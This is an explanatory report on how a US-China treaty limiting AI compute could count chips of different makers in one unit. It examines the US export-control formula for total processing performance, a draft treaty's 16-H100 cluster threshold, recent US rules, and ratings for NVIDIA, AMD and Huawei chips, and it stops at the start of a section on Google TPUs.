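# Measuring AI Compute Uniformly Across NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and Wafer-Scale Chips Under a Treaty

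## What would a treaty count, and in what unit?

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. The term covers both the hardware and the amount of calculation it performs. A developer trains a model by running a huge amount of arithmetic over data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, and the largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips at once. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, so lawmakers have begun to include compute thresholds in their rules. The European Union's AI Act sets one, and a 2023 US executive order set one until President Trump revoked the order.

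A treaty limiting AI compute would apply the same idea internationally, with states agreeing to stay below some quantity and checking on one another. No such treaty is in force. The case for one rests on facts set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that a government can withhold, that draw a lot of power when thousands of them run together, and that come from a very concentrated supply chain. The paper adds that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is reasonable for one type of chip doing one type of work, but much less obvious for chips of different designs from rival makers, which a treaty between the United States and China would have to add together.

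### What the hardware does

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist mostly of large tables of numbers called weights. To train or use one, a computer repeatedly multiplies lists of numbers by these tables. An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, with thousands of simple circuits that multiply and add in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor has a modest number of versatile cores.

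The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, or MAC, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights takes a million MACs. By convention each MAC counts as two operations, so this is two million floating-point operations, or FLOP ("floating-point" is the usual way computers store numbers that aren't whole). FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the rate. A law article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares the work to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate its speed. Makers of accelerators quote their speed in TFLOP/s, trillions of floating-point operations per second.

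A chip's speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits it uses to store each number. FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so a chip that handles both formats often runs about twice as fast in the shorter one. The NVIDIA H100, a widely used accelerator, peaks at 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 and about 1,980 in FP8, so a peak speed quoted for it without the format is ambiguous by a factor of two.

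Those are theoretical maximums. The weights sit in memory, which on most high-end accelerators means stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. When the memory can't deliver numbers as quickly as the circuits can multiply them, the circuits sit idle. Large models also run across many chips that have to exchange intermediate results, and slow links between the chips add to the idle time. A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak that it reaches on a real job.

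### Capacity and usage

A treaty could measure the chips a state holds, the size of any one cluster (a group of chips working as a single system), or the operations used in one training run. The first two measure capacity, the rate at which the hardware could compute, and the third measures usage, the computing the hardware has done.

Checking holdings, cluster size and usage takes different kinds of evidence. Inspectors can estimate a state's holdings from factory output, sales records and site visits. For cluster size, they also need to know which chips work together. Usage is harder to check because a chip looks much the same after a forbidden run as before it. Someone has to record the operations as they happen or reconstruct them later, then separate training from inference, which means running the finished model for users. For a popular system, inference can take several orders of magnitude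 more operations than training.

Even what counts as part of a training run is unsettled. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. The EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so two states could honestly report different totals for the same model.

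One formula connects capacity to usage:

operations = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Take 16 H100s working in FP8 at half their peak. Sixteen chips at 1,980 TFLOP/s each, times 0.5, give about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate they need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. (Those totals are the two thresholds in the draft treaty described below.) The same sum for larger clusters, still at 50 per cent utilisation, gives these times:

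| Cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The bottom row probably overstates the cluster's speed, since it assumes that 100,000 chips stay as busy as 16 do. Even so, it shows why a limit on usage alone would be fragile. The owner of a very large cluster could cross the upper threshold in an afternoon, before an inspector had time to react. A limit on unmonitored capacity would give inspectors more time.

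By the same formula, if a bad unit puts the agreed rating of a foreign chip at half its real performance, every time in the table halves for the chip's owner, and a cluster twice the intended size passes as legal.

### The draft treaty and its unit

One proposal, a draft treaty, sets specific numbers. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction if built with anything like present methods. The treaty pages name no authors.

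*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four members of MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The paper cites estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so developers had already passed the upper limit by 2025. Existing models could stay in use.

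The paper and the website agree on the figures they share: the two training thresholds, a cutoff of 16 "H100-equivalents" for unmonitored clusters, and a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The paper's main text doesn't give the H100-equivalent a numerical value and leaves the legal wording to an appendix. The figures for the unit come from the definitions in *Article II* on the If Anyone Builds It website.

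The draft defines one H100-equivalent as the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 SXM (the server version of the chip), which it sets at 990 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840. The US government devised TPP for its export controls. It is a chip's peak speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip is processing. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips whose combined TPP is above 253,440, or 16 H100-equivalents. The combined TPP is the sum of the TPP of the individual chips. Confusingly, 16 H100s have a combined speed of 15,840 TFLOP/s, the same number as the TPP of one H100, because the number of chips and the bit length are both 16.

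The limit applies only above 16, so two standard servers with eight H100s each are not covered. The draft's example of a covered cluster is three such servers in one building. Separate tests, based on location and link speed, determine when scattered chips count as one cluster, and another rule covers how to count training operations in different number formats. The definition of an AI chip is less precise. It includes specialised chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and possibly other hardware that someone could repurpose, with a note that an annex would have to be more precise.

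The draft would let owners keep their chips. Covered clusters would have to sit in declared, monitored facilities but could keep running old models, and large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands. A count of national holdings would still matter. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so states would have to find existing chips as well as track new production.

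### Why sixteen

In their notes on If Anyone Builds It, the drafters explain the figure partly by the arithmetic above. Somebody with 16 undeclared H100s could reach the lower training threshold in about a week, which the drafters accept, but would need two years to reach the prohibited one. They call their assumptions, FP8 and 50 per cent utilisation, "realistic but optimistic". In FP16 at the same utilisation, both times double, to about two weeks and four years.

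Few private individuals own the half a million dollars' worth of accelerators needed to cross the threshold, and nobody would cross it by accident with a few old games consoles.

The difficulty of detection seems to have kept the number from going lower. The drafters think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, expect detection to become quite difficult below 100, and concede that even a limit of 16 will be challenging to enforce. So the figure is a compromise between what might be dangerous and what inspectors could hope to find, and no calculation produces it exactly. A footnote to the definitions describes it as twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe, and the notes say it may have to come down to 8.

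The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would also have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink to about 5 H100-equivalents after one year and fewer than 2 after two. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict AI research along with compute. Without such a restriction, any limit on chips would eventually have to cover consumer computers.

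### The chips a common unit has to cover

Four families of hardware are enough to show most of the difficulty. NVIDIA, an American company, makes graphics processing units (GPUs) such as the H100. GPUs were originally made for drawing images and now do much of the world's AI training. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, makes the Ascend line. Google designs its tensor processing units (TPUs) largely for its own data centres and rents them to customers. Cerebras, an American company, makes wafer-scale processors. Chipmakers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of separate chips, but Cerebras keeps nearly the whole wafer as a single processor about the size of a dinner plate.

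Counting devices would be unfair across these families because one wafer would count the same as one GPU. The draft's examples of covered clusters come from three of the families: NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs; Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips; and a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips. The draft includes no wafer-scale example.

An agreement on usage would also need a way to observe the chips at work. One option is an external module, a verification device that inspectors attach to a chip, server or network link without altering the chip's design. It is attractive because today's chips have few built-in security mechanisms that a rival state could rely on, and the treaty's drafters expect robust ones to take another two to five years to develop.

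### Where negotiations stand

The United States and China have a new official channel on AI, but its remit is much narrower than a compute limit. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Days later they announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, both in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except for the name, which is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the White House's version and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in Beijing's. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks concern the superintelligence that MIRI wants to prevent.

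Both versions give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expects the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists the agenda as common grades of AI risk, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a wider role for other countries. Neither description of the talks includes a limit on chips or training runs, or a method of counting them.

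The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but made no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appears in no written statement from the meeting, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology during the trip. Washington had just tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

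The two governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. They also scheduled another meeting of the presidents for the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and suggested starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. An incident channel would be a modest example.

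## How is total processing performance calculated, and how do US rules use it?

The draft treaty takes its unit from the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on which commercial goods need a government licence for export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules and keeps a list of controlled goods. Entry 3A090 of the list covers AI chips, and BIS defines total processing performance (TPP) in the technical notes to that entry.

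When the entry first appeared in October 2022, it had four sub-paragraphs for different kinds of processing unit, plus a threshold for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. One of the 43 public comments on the rule objected that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS (2023) disagreed, but dropped the data-exchange threshold and replaced the four sub-paragraphs with two, partly to make the calculation easier. BIS settled the new parameters after long consultation with its advisory committees, so the unit that the treaty's drafters want rival states to share began as a compromise between the US government and companies it regulates.

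### The formula, clause by clause

BIS rates a chip as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of MACs that the chip can perform each second, in trillions.

The formula includes a factor of 2 because each MAC counts as two operations. Datasheet speeds in TFLOP/s already include this factor, so entering the H100's 990 TFLOP/s as a MAC rate would give twice the correct rating.

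The MAC rate must be the theoretical maximum, with no allowance for utilisation. The H100 has 528 matrix units, each of which can perform 512 FP16 MACs per clock cycle, and its clock runs at about 1.83 billion cycles a second, which gives about 495 trillion MACs per second. Clock speed is partly the maker's choice, so the same silicon can have a lower TPP when sold in a slower version.

The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. This matters for chips that multiply numbers of unequal length, such as an 8-bit input by a 4-bit weight. If a chip can do 1,000 trillion such operations per second, its TPP is 8,000, whereas using the shorter length would give 4,000. The bit length of the running total does not affect the rating, although chips often keep the total in a longer format to avoid rounding errors.

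Multiplying by bit length offsets the speed a chip gains from using shorter numbers. In an example from the BIS notes, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers (300 MacTOPS) or 300 TFLOP/s in a 16-bit format (150 MacTOPS). Integers and floating-point numbers of the same length count equally.

If a chip contains several kinds of processing unit, the exporter has to add up their ratings. For example, a hypothetical chip might have one block that reaches 250 TFLOP/s in FP16 and another that performs 150 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The blocks have ratings of 4,000 and 1,200, so the chip's TPP is 5,200, above the 4,800 threshold that neither block would reach alone.

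Where a chip supports several number formats, the one with the highest TPP counts. NVIDIA's published speeds for the H100 show how much depends on this clause:

| Number format | Peak speed, TFLOP/s | Bit length | Speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 64 | 2,176 |
| FP32 | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| FP16 | 990 | 16 | 15,840 |
| FP8 | 1,980 | 8 | 15,840 |

FP64 and FP32 are longer formats that scientists use for simulations. The H100 runs them on different circuits from its FP16 and FP8 matrix units, and far more slowly, even after adjusting for their length. If exporters could choose the format, they would pick FP32 and report about a seventh of the chip's performance. The last two rows match because the H100 runs FP8 exactly twice as fast as FP16. Other chips may not, and where the results differ, the exporter must use the higher one.

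Only dense speeds, at which the chip carries out every operation, count toward TPP. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and their makers may advertise the faster, sparse speed. NVIDIA's datasheet gives the H100's FP8 speed as 3,958 TFLOP/s "with sparsity". Using that figure would give a TPP of about 31,700, double the official rating.

BIS assumes that a chip's MAC rate is the highest one its maker claims in a manual or brochure, so an exporter can classify the chip without testing it. This works reasonably well for chips sold on the open market, where sellers have an incentive to advertise their best speed. A treaty that capped national totals would reverse that incentive. A company that sold only to domestic customers could understate its chips' speed or publish no figure at all, and its government would have no reason to correct it.

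### The thresholds and the chips they cover

Entry 3A090 covers graphics processing units, tensor processing units, neural processors, in-memory processors, vision processors, text processors, co-processors and accelerators, adaptive processors, field-programmable logic devices and application-specific chips. The list is open-ended because the note uses the word "includes", so a new design, such as a wafer-scale processor, isn't exempt just because it has a new name.

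BIS applies three TPP thresholds to these chips. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under paragraph a, the stricter of the rule's two paragraphs, whatever its other properties. The two lower thresholds apply only in combination with performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. If its density is high enough, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more can fall under paragraph b, and one with 1,600 or more can fall under either paragraph. The three thresholds are equivalent to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1 H100s.

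Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, so a chip's purpose or marketing can decide whether the entry covers it. The exemption does not apply above 4,800, which is why the controls cover NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games with a TPP of about 5,300.

### From a test of one chip to a sum of many

TPP didn't need to be very accurate for this original purpose. BIS wanted to decide which chips need a licence, so a chip's rating only had to fall on the correct side of a threshold. If BIS's formula had given the H100 a rating of 14,000 instead of 15,840, the chip would still have needed a licence, because both figures are about three times the threshold.

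Rating errors matter more when TPP is summed than when it is compared with a threshold. If H100s were rated at 14,000, the total for a warehouse of 1,000 would be 1.84 million TPP too low, equal to 116 H100s at the proper rating. Summing TPP also assumes that about ten chips rated at 1,600 can substitute for one H100. BIS did not have to assume this when it drew up the thresholds.

The TPP formula already adds up the processing units within a chip, and BIS adds up the chips in a shipment or a building in the same way to get what it calls aggregate TPP. But the units on one chip share memory and very fast connections, while chips in separate servers may share neither. Unlike a single chip's TPP, the total also depends on which chips are counted, whose they are and over what period. BIS has defined these differently in each of its three rules based on aggregate TPP.

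### Country caps under the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into tiers. Close US allies faced no national cap, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely shut out. For most other countries, BIS capped the chips that exporters could ship under ordinary licences at 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

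Under a BIS licence exception for smaller orders, one recipient could take up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. Exporters had to notify the agency before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The recipient had to send an email once it had used up its allowance across all its suppliers. Putting that duty on the recipient made sense because a supplier can't see what its competitors have delivered, but it left the count to the party with the most to gain from understating it.

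For the largest cloud companies, the rule limited the share of computing power they could place abroad. It barred certain approved companies from placing more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside a group of listed countries, according to the text that CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade regulations, still carried in August 2026. BIS measured that power as the aggregate TPP of all chips that met the terms of paragraph a and belonged to the company, its subsidiaries or its parents. Weaker chips counted as zero, so a company could have installed any number of them abroad without coming closer to the limit.

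The country caps shared a bigger gap for treaty purposes. They counted only chips that came under US export law, so a country could have bought Huawei accelerators without using any of its allowance. The United States could accept this in a rule about its own technology, but an agreement on how much compute each country may have would need to count Huawei chips too, with a rating that both sides trusted.

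The caps were never tested in practice. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. No country reached its limit, and no government disputed a chip's rating. The Diffusion Rule is therefore evidence that officials could write a national compute budget in TPP, but little evidence of whether they could have administered one.

### January 2026: a ceiling, and a laboratory to check it

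The Trump administration used TPP to relax its licensing policy for some chips exported from the United States to China and Macau. Officials previously presumed they would refuse a licence for advanced AI chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, they judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter meets a series of conditions. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can exchange data with its memory.

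BIS names two chips that qualify, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, with more and faster memory. AMD's published FP16 speed of about 1,307 TFLOP/s gives the MI325X a TPP of roughly 20,900, just under the ceiling of 21,000. BIS seems to have chosen that ceiling to fit existing products, and its text includes no calculation of what a chip of that speed would let a buyer do.

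Applicants must report a chip's TPP, total memory bandwidth, rate of data exchange with other devices, amount of memory packaged with it, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. They must also explain any change in these specifications since the model's launch or an earlier shipment, which would expose a maker who sold a cut-down or faster chip under a familiar name.

The rule also limits quantity. The aggregate TPP of a product going to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the aggregate TPP of the same product that US customers have received since its launch. Because both totals cover the same product, the TPP cancels out, leaving a limit on the number of devices that errors in the TPP formula can't affect. If US customers have received 100,000 H200s, China and Macau may receive up to 50,000. The limit is not very tight, since 50,000 H200s come to 792 million TPP, slightly more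 than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a capped country over three years.

What is new for a treaty is the testing. Before export, an independent laboratory must review every shipment and certify the exporter's description. BIS sets these conditions:

- The laboratory has its headquarters in the United States, tests the chips there, and isn't under the control of a company from China, Macau or another embargoed country.
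- It has no financial interest in any party to the sale and earns nothing from the export except its testing fee.
- It has the expertise to confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, data-exchange rate and packaged memory are at or below the figures in the application.

BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. The laboratory may test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip. This keeps the cost manageable for shipments of tens of thousands of chips, but a few altered chips in a large batch could go undetected.

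The exporter still declares the TPP, but a separate laboratory must now check it on real hardware. The laboratory confirms only that the chip is no faster than declared. This also suits a treaty, where the worry would be owners understating their chips' performance.

BIS doesn't prescribe how to measure TPP, and a test program will normally fall somewhat short of the theoretical maximum. If a laboratory measures 900 TFLOP/s on a chip declared at 990, the result is consistent with the declaration but doesn't establish that 990 is the limit. The laboratory would also have to check the number of matrix units and the chip's highest clock speed, which may mean relying on the maker's documents again. The US arrangement also depends on American laboratories testing chips that American companies want to sell. China would be unlikely to accept the same laboratories as judges of Huawei's chips, and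 Huawei has no export licence to gain by sending them.

### November 2026: adding up a data centre

BIS had long held that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that earlier guidance and describes the new rule as a significant exception to it. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, so it has legal force while the agency still takes comments. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November, and it took effect four days later.

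According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), a supplier needs a licence when it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or with a parent there, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The total can come from one data centre or several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At 15,840 TPP per chip, the 758th chip crosses the threshold.

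The same unit now carries limits of very different sizes:

| Source of the limit | What it covers | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 3A090 | One chip | 4,800 | 0.3 |
| January 2026 rule | One chip for China or Macau | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| Draft treaty | One unmonitored cluster | 253,440 | 16 |
| November 2026 rule | Computing provided to companies from embargoed countries | 12,000,000 | 758 |
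| Diffusion Rule | One recipient's yearly allowance | 26,900,000 | 1,698 |
| Diffusion Rule | One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,874 |

The November threshold is 47 times the draft treaty's. If H100s run FP8 at half of peak speed, as the treaty drafters assume, 758 of them would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. So a Chinese company could rent slightly less compute than the American limit and complete a training run of the size the draft would prohibit. BIS set the number to keep "significant" volumes of compute from certain customers, which is a looser aim than stopping every training run above a fixed size.

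The November total also measures something different from the earlier ones. The Diffusion Rule added up chips that had crossed a border or that a company owned. The new rule adds up the computing power that a data centre makes available to particular customers, so a facility with 100,000 H100s can be well within the limit if it rents only 500 to a Chinese firm. Because the limit applies to capacity, the figure is the same whether a customer rents the chips for a weekend or a year, even though the year-long rental allows about 180 times as much work.

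It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined. The National Law Review describes it as access for "a company", while the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to access for "companies". If a data centre in Malaysia rents 8 million TPP to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, it complies if the limit applies to each firm, but exceeds the limit by a third if it applies to both together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the mechanics of aggregation among the key issues on which companies should consider commenting.

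The count also depends on how the chips are used. A data centre can leave out computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, if it files with BIS. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule later, when their owner starts renting them to different customers. The count therefore requires records of who uses which chips and for what, because inspecting the hardware would not reveal this. BIS expects exporters to obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, and a data centre's inability to supply them is a warning sign.

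The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of resale to embargoed countries, unless the final customer is an American company. Exempt sales must be reported monthly, with the product, its TPP, the quantity, the date, the destination and the parties with their ultimate parents. These reports contain most of the information a treaty register of chips would need, but they cover only some sales to five countries.

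BIS doesn't appear to have changed the formula. The rule amends the parts of the regulations that contain definitions and entry 3A090. The National Law Review's summary reports changes to the entry's notes on who may design and certify advanced chips, but none to the calculation of TPP. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) confirms that the 21,000 ceiling for sales to China remains. The thresholds may still change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

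## Does total processing performance rate NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and wafer-scale chips comparably?

BIS wrote its total processing performance (TPP) formula for chips that come with a datasheet. Rating such a chip takes one multiplication per number format, speed times bit length. For example, 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP16, 2,000 in FP8 and 4,000 in FP4 (a 4-bit format) each come to 16,000 TPP, or about one H100.

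The method is less reliable when a maker quotes a rate for only one number format, gives a total for a whole rack, or has no reason to publish much. For several chips that a treaty would have to count, the rate comes from analysts, journalists or calculations based on the maker's other claims.

### NVIDIA and AMD

The H200 and H100 have the same TPP because they use the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H200's better memory helps it run trained models, but doesn't raise its TPP.

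AMD's MI300X is just as easy to rate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives its FP16 speed as 1,307.4 TFLOP/s, which makes 20,918 TPP, or 1.32 H100s. CSET also gives the H100's speed as 989.5 TFLOP/s, where the draft treaty uses 990. The difference is about 500 chips in a million, which is too small to dispute, but a treaty should still specify the rounding.

Starting with Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, "an NVIDIA chip" no longer has one obvious rating. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at one-third of a Blackwell, and its figure for the 910C works out to 781 TFLOP/s in a 16-bit format. A Blackwell should therefore reach about 2,340 TFLOP/s, or 37,500 TPP.

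TPP overstates the later B300 for a developer who never uses FP4. The H100 and H200 do no arithmetic in formats shorter than 8 bits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates NVIDIA's hardware support for shorter formats to 2024. On the B300, FP4 runs three times as fast as FP8, according to the Institute for Progress. Halving the bit length while tripling the speed raises TPP by half, so FP4 sets the rating. If the B300's FP8 speed is twice the 2,340 TFLOP/s above, its FP4 speed is about 14,060 TFLOP/s and its TPP about 56,200. The register would then list each chip as 3.6 H100-equivalents, but a developer who never uses FP4 could use only 2.4.

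For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* gives 35 PFLOP/s (35,000 TFLOP/s) in FP4 "for training". That makes 140,000 TPP, or 8.8 H100s. The figure is probably dense, because NVIDIA's method of skipping zeros needs at least two zeros in every group of four numbers, which suits trained models better than models still in training. If it were a sparse rating like the one NVIDIA quotes for the H100, the TPP would be half as large. The same article lists AMD's MI455X at 40 PFLOP/s in FP4, or 160,000 TPP, but doesn't specify whether that rate is also for training.

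### Huawei

Huawei's Ascend 910B is a series of at least four models, with FP16 speeds that CSET puts between 280 and 400 TFLOP/s. Their TPP ranges from 4,480 to 6,400, so the slowest model falls below the 4,800 threshold in the US rules and the fastest is well above it. The names are also easy to confuse, because Huawei's first generation, sold from 2019, includes a different chip called the "Ascend 910 B", with a space, while the 910B is second-generation.

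The technical manuals CSET used were sometimes inconsistent. Some listed the slowest 910B's clock speed as 1.5 GHz and others as 1.65 GHz, which changes any rating calculated from the clock speed by 10 per cent. For another model, the stated clock speed could not produce the stated performance, and CSET concluded that the clock figure was an error.

Huawei also changed which parts of the chip it counts in its reported performance. Each Ascend core has a matrix unit, which does most of the AI arithmetic, and one or two vector units, which handle simpler operations on lists of numbers. Huawei counted only the matrix units for the original 910 but added the vector units for the 910B. The best 910B's reported performance is 80 TFLOP/s higher than the best 910's, and CSET attributes 20 TFLOP/s of that to the change in counting.

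The new method may be closer to the BIS rule, which requires exporters to add up all the processing units on a chip. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x* describes matrix and vector work running on independent cores that load their own code, so both can plausibly run at once. But NVIDIA's 990 TFLOP/s covers only the H100's matrix units. Its general-purpose cores reach another 67 TFLOP/s in FP32. If they could run at full speed alongside the matrix units, they would add 67 × 32 = 2,144 TPP, or 14 per cent, to the H100's rating.

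The newest Ascend chips can be used to check how much this matters. Huawei's specifications for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD list 31.1 PFLOP/s in FP16, 58.8 in FP8 and 114.1 in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips. Per chip, that is 486, 919 and 1,783 TFLOP/s. Lockwood, who keeps detailed public notes on AI hardware, reports from a Huawei white paper that the matrix units double their speed each time the bit length halves, and that Huawei's published totals for the sister chip, the 950PR, include the vector units.

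The 433 TFLOP/s gap between the FP8 and FP16 speeds should be the speed of the matrix units in FP16, which leaves 53 TFLOP/s for the vector units. The gap between the 4-bit and 8-bit speeds is 864 TFLOP/s, almost exactly twice 433, as expected if matrix speed doubles when the number of bits halves. The matrix units alone come to about 6,930 TPP in any format, and the vector units add about 850 in FP16.

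Counting only matrix units on both chips gives the 950DT 0.44 times the TPP of an H100. Counting the other cores as well gives 0.43. The published figures use Huawei's method for one chip and NVIDIA's for the other, which gives 0.49 and overstates the Huawei chip's relative performance by about 12 per cent. Huawei advertises the 950 series on its 4-bit speed, but in the published figures FP16 sets its TPP, because the vector units add the same throughput at both precisions and TPP multiplies it by 16 at FP16 but only by 4 at 4-bit.

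The name "Ascend 950DT" also covers chips of different speeds. Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* page describes an air-cooled machine, the Atlas 650E, whose eight 950DTs total 3.40 PFLOP/s in FP16, or 425 TFLOP/s (6,800 TPP) each. Lockwood lists a top version at 547 TFLOP/s, or 8,752 TPP. The fastest version's rating is 29 per cent higher than the slowest's, and a customs form that gave only the name would not show which version was shipped.

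Forecasts for the 950 series exceeded the performance of most of the products. In September 2025, Huawei's roadmap keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), promised 1 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 2 PFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, or 8,000 TPP. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, uses the 2 PFLOP/s figure for the 950PR. *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the card that went on sale delivers 1.56 PFLOP/s. Its rating, again set by FP16, is 6,800 TPP. Entering the roadmap figure in a register would therefore have overstated the card's TPP by 18 per cent.

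For the older 910C, Huawei's keynote gave only a system total, "up to 300 PFLOPS" for 384 chips, without a format. If the format is FP16, each chip has 781 TFLOP/s and 12,500 TPP. If it is FP8, the TPP is half that. SemiAnalysis describes the total as dense and 16-bit, and a paper by Huawei engineers supports this indirectly. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-R1, run in 8-bit integers, processed 6,688 tokens (word fragments) a second per chip, or 4.45 for each TFLOP/s of capacity. Those figures imply 1,503 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 12,000 TPP. The Institute for Progress puts the H200 about 32 per cent ahead of the 910C, which implies a similar figure.

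The 910C's TPP is therefore more than 50% higher than that of most of its successors. The 950DT improves on the 910C by supporting short floating-point formats that the 910C lacks and by having faster links to other chips. Huawei's next generation, the Ascend 960, should be its first to match an H100's TPP, since its planned 2 PFLOP/s in FP8 gives a TPP of 16,000. Lockwood reports that Huawei has brought the first version forward to early 2027.

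### Google

Google's published figures for TPU peak speed in each number format are patchy because it mostly keeps the chips in its own data centres and so seldom has to classify one for export. Customers who rent TPUs also care more about the price of a job than about peak speed.
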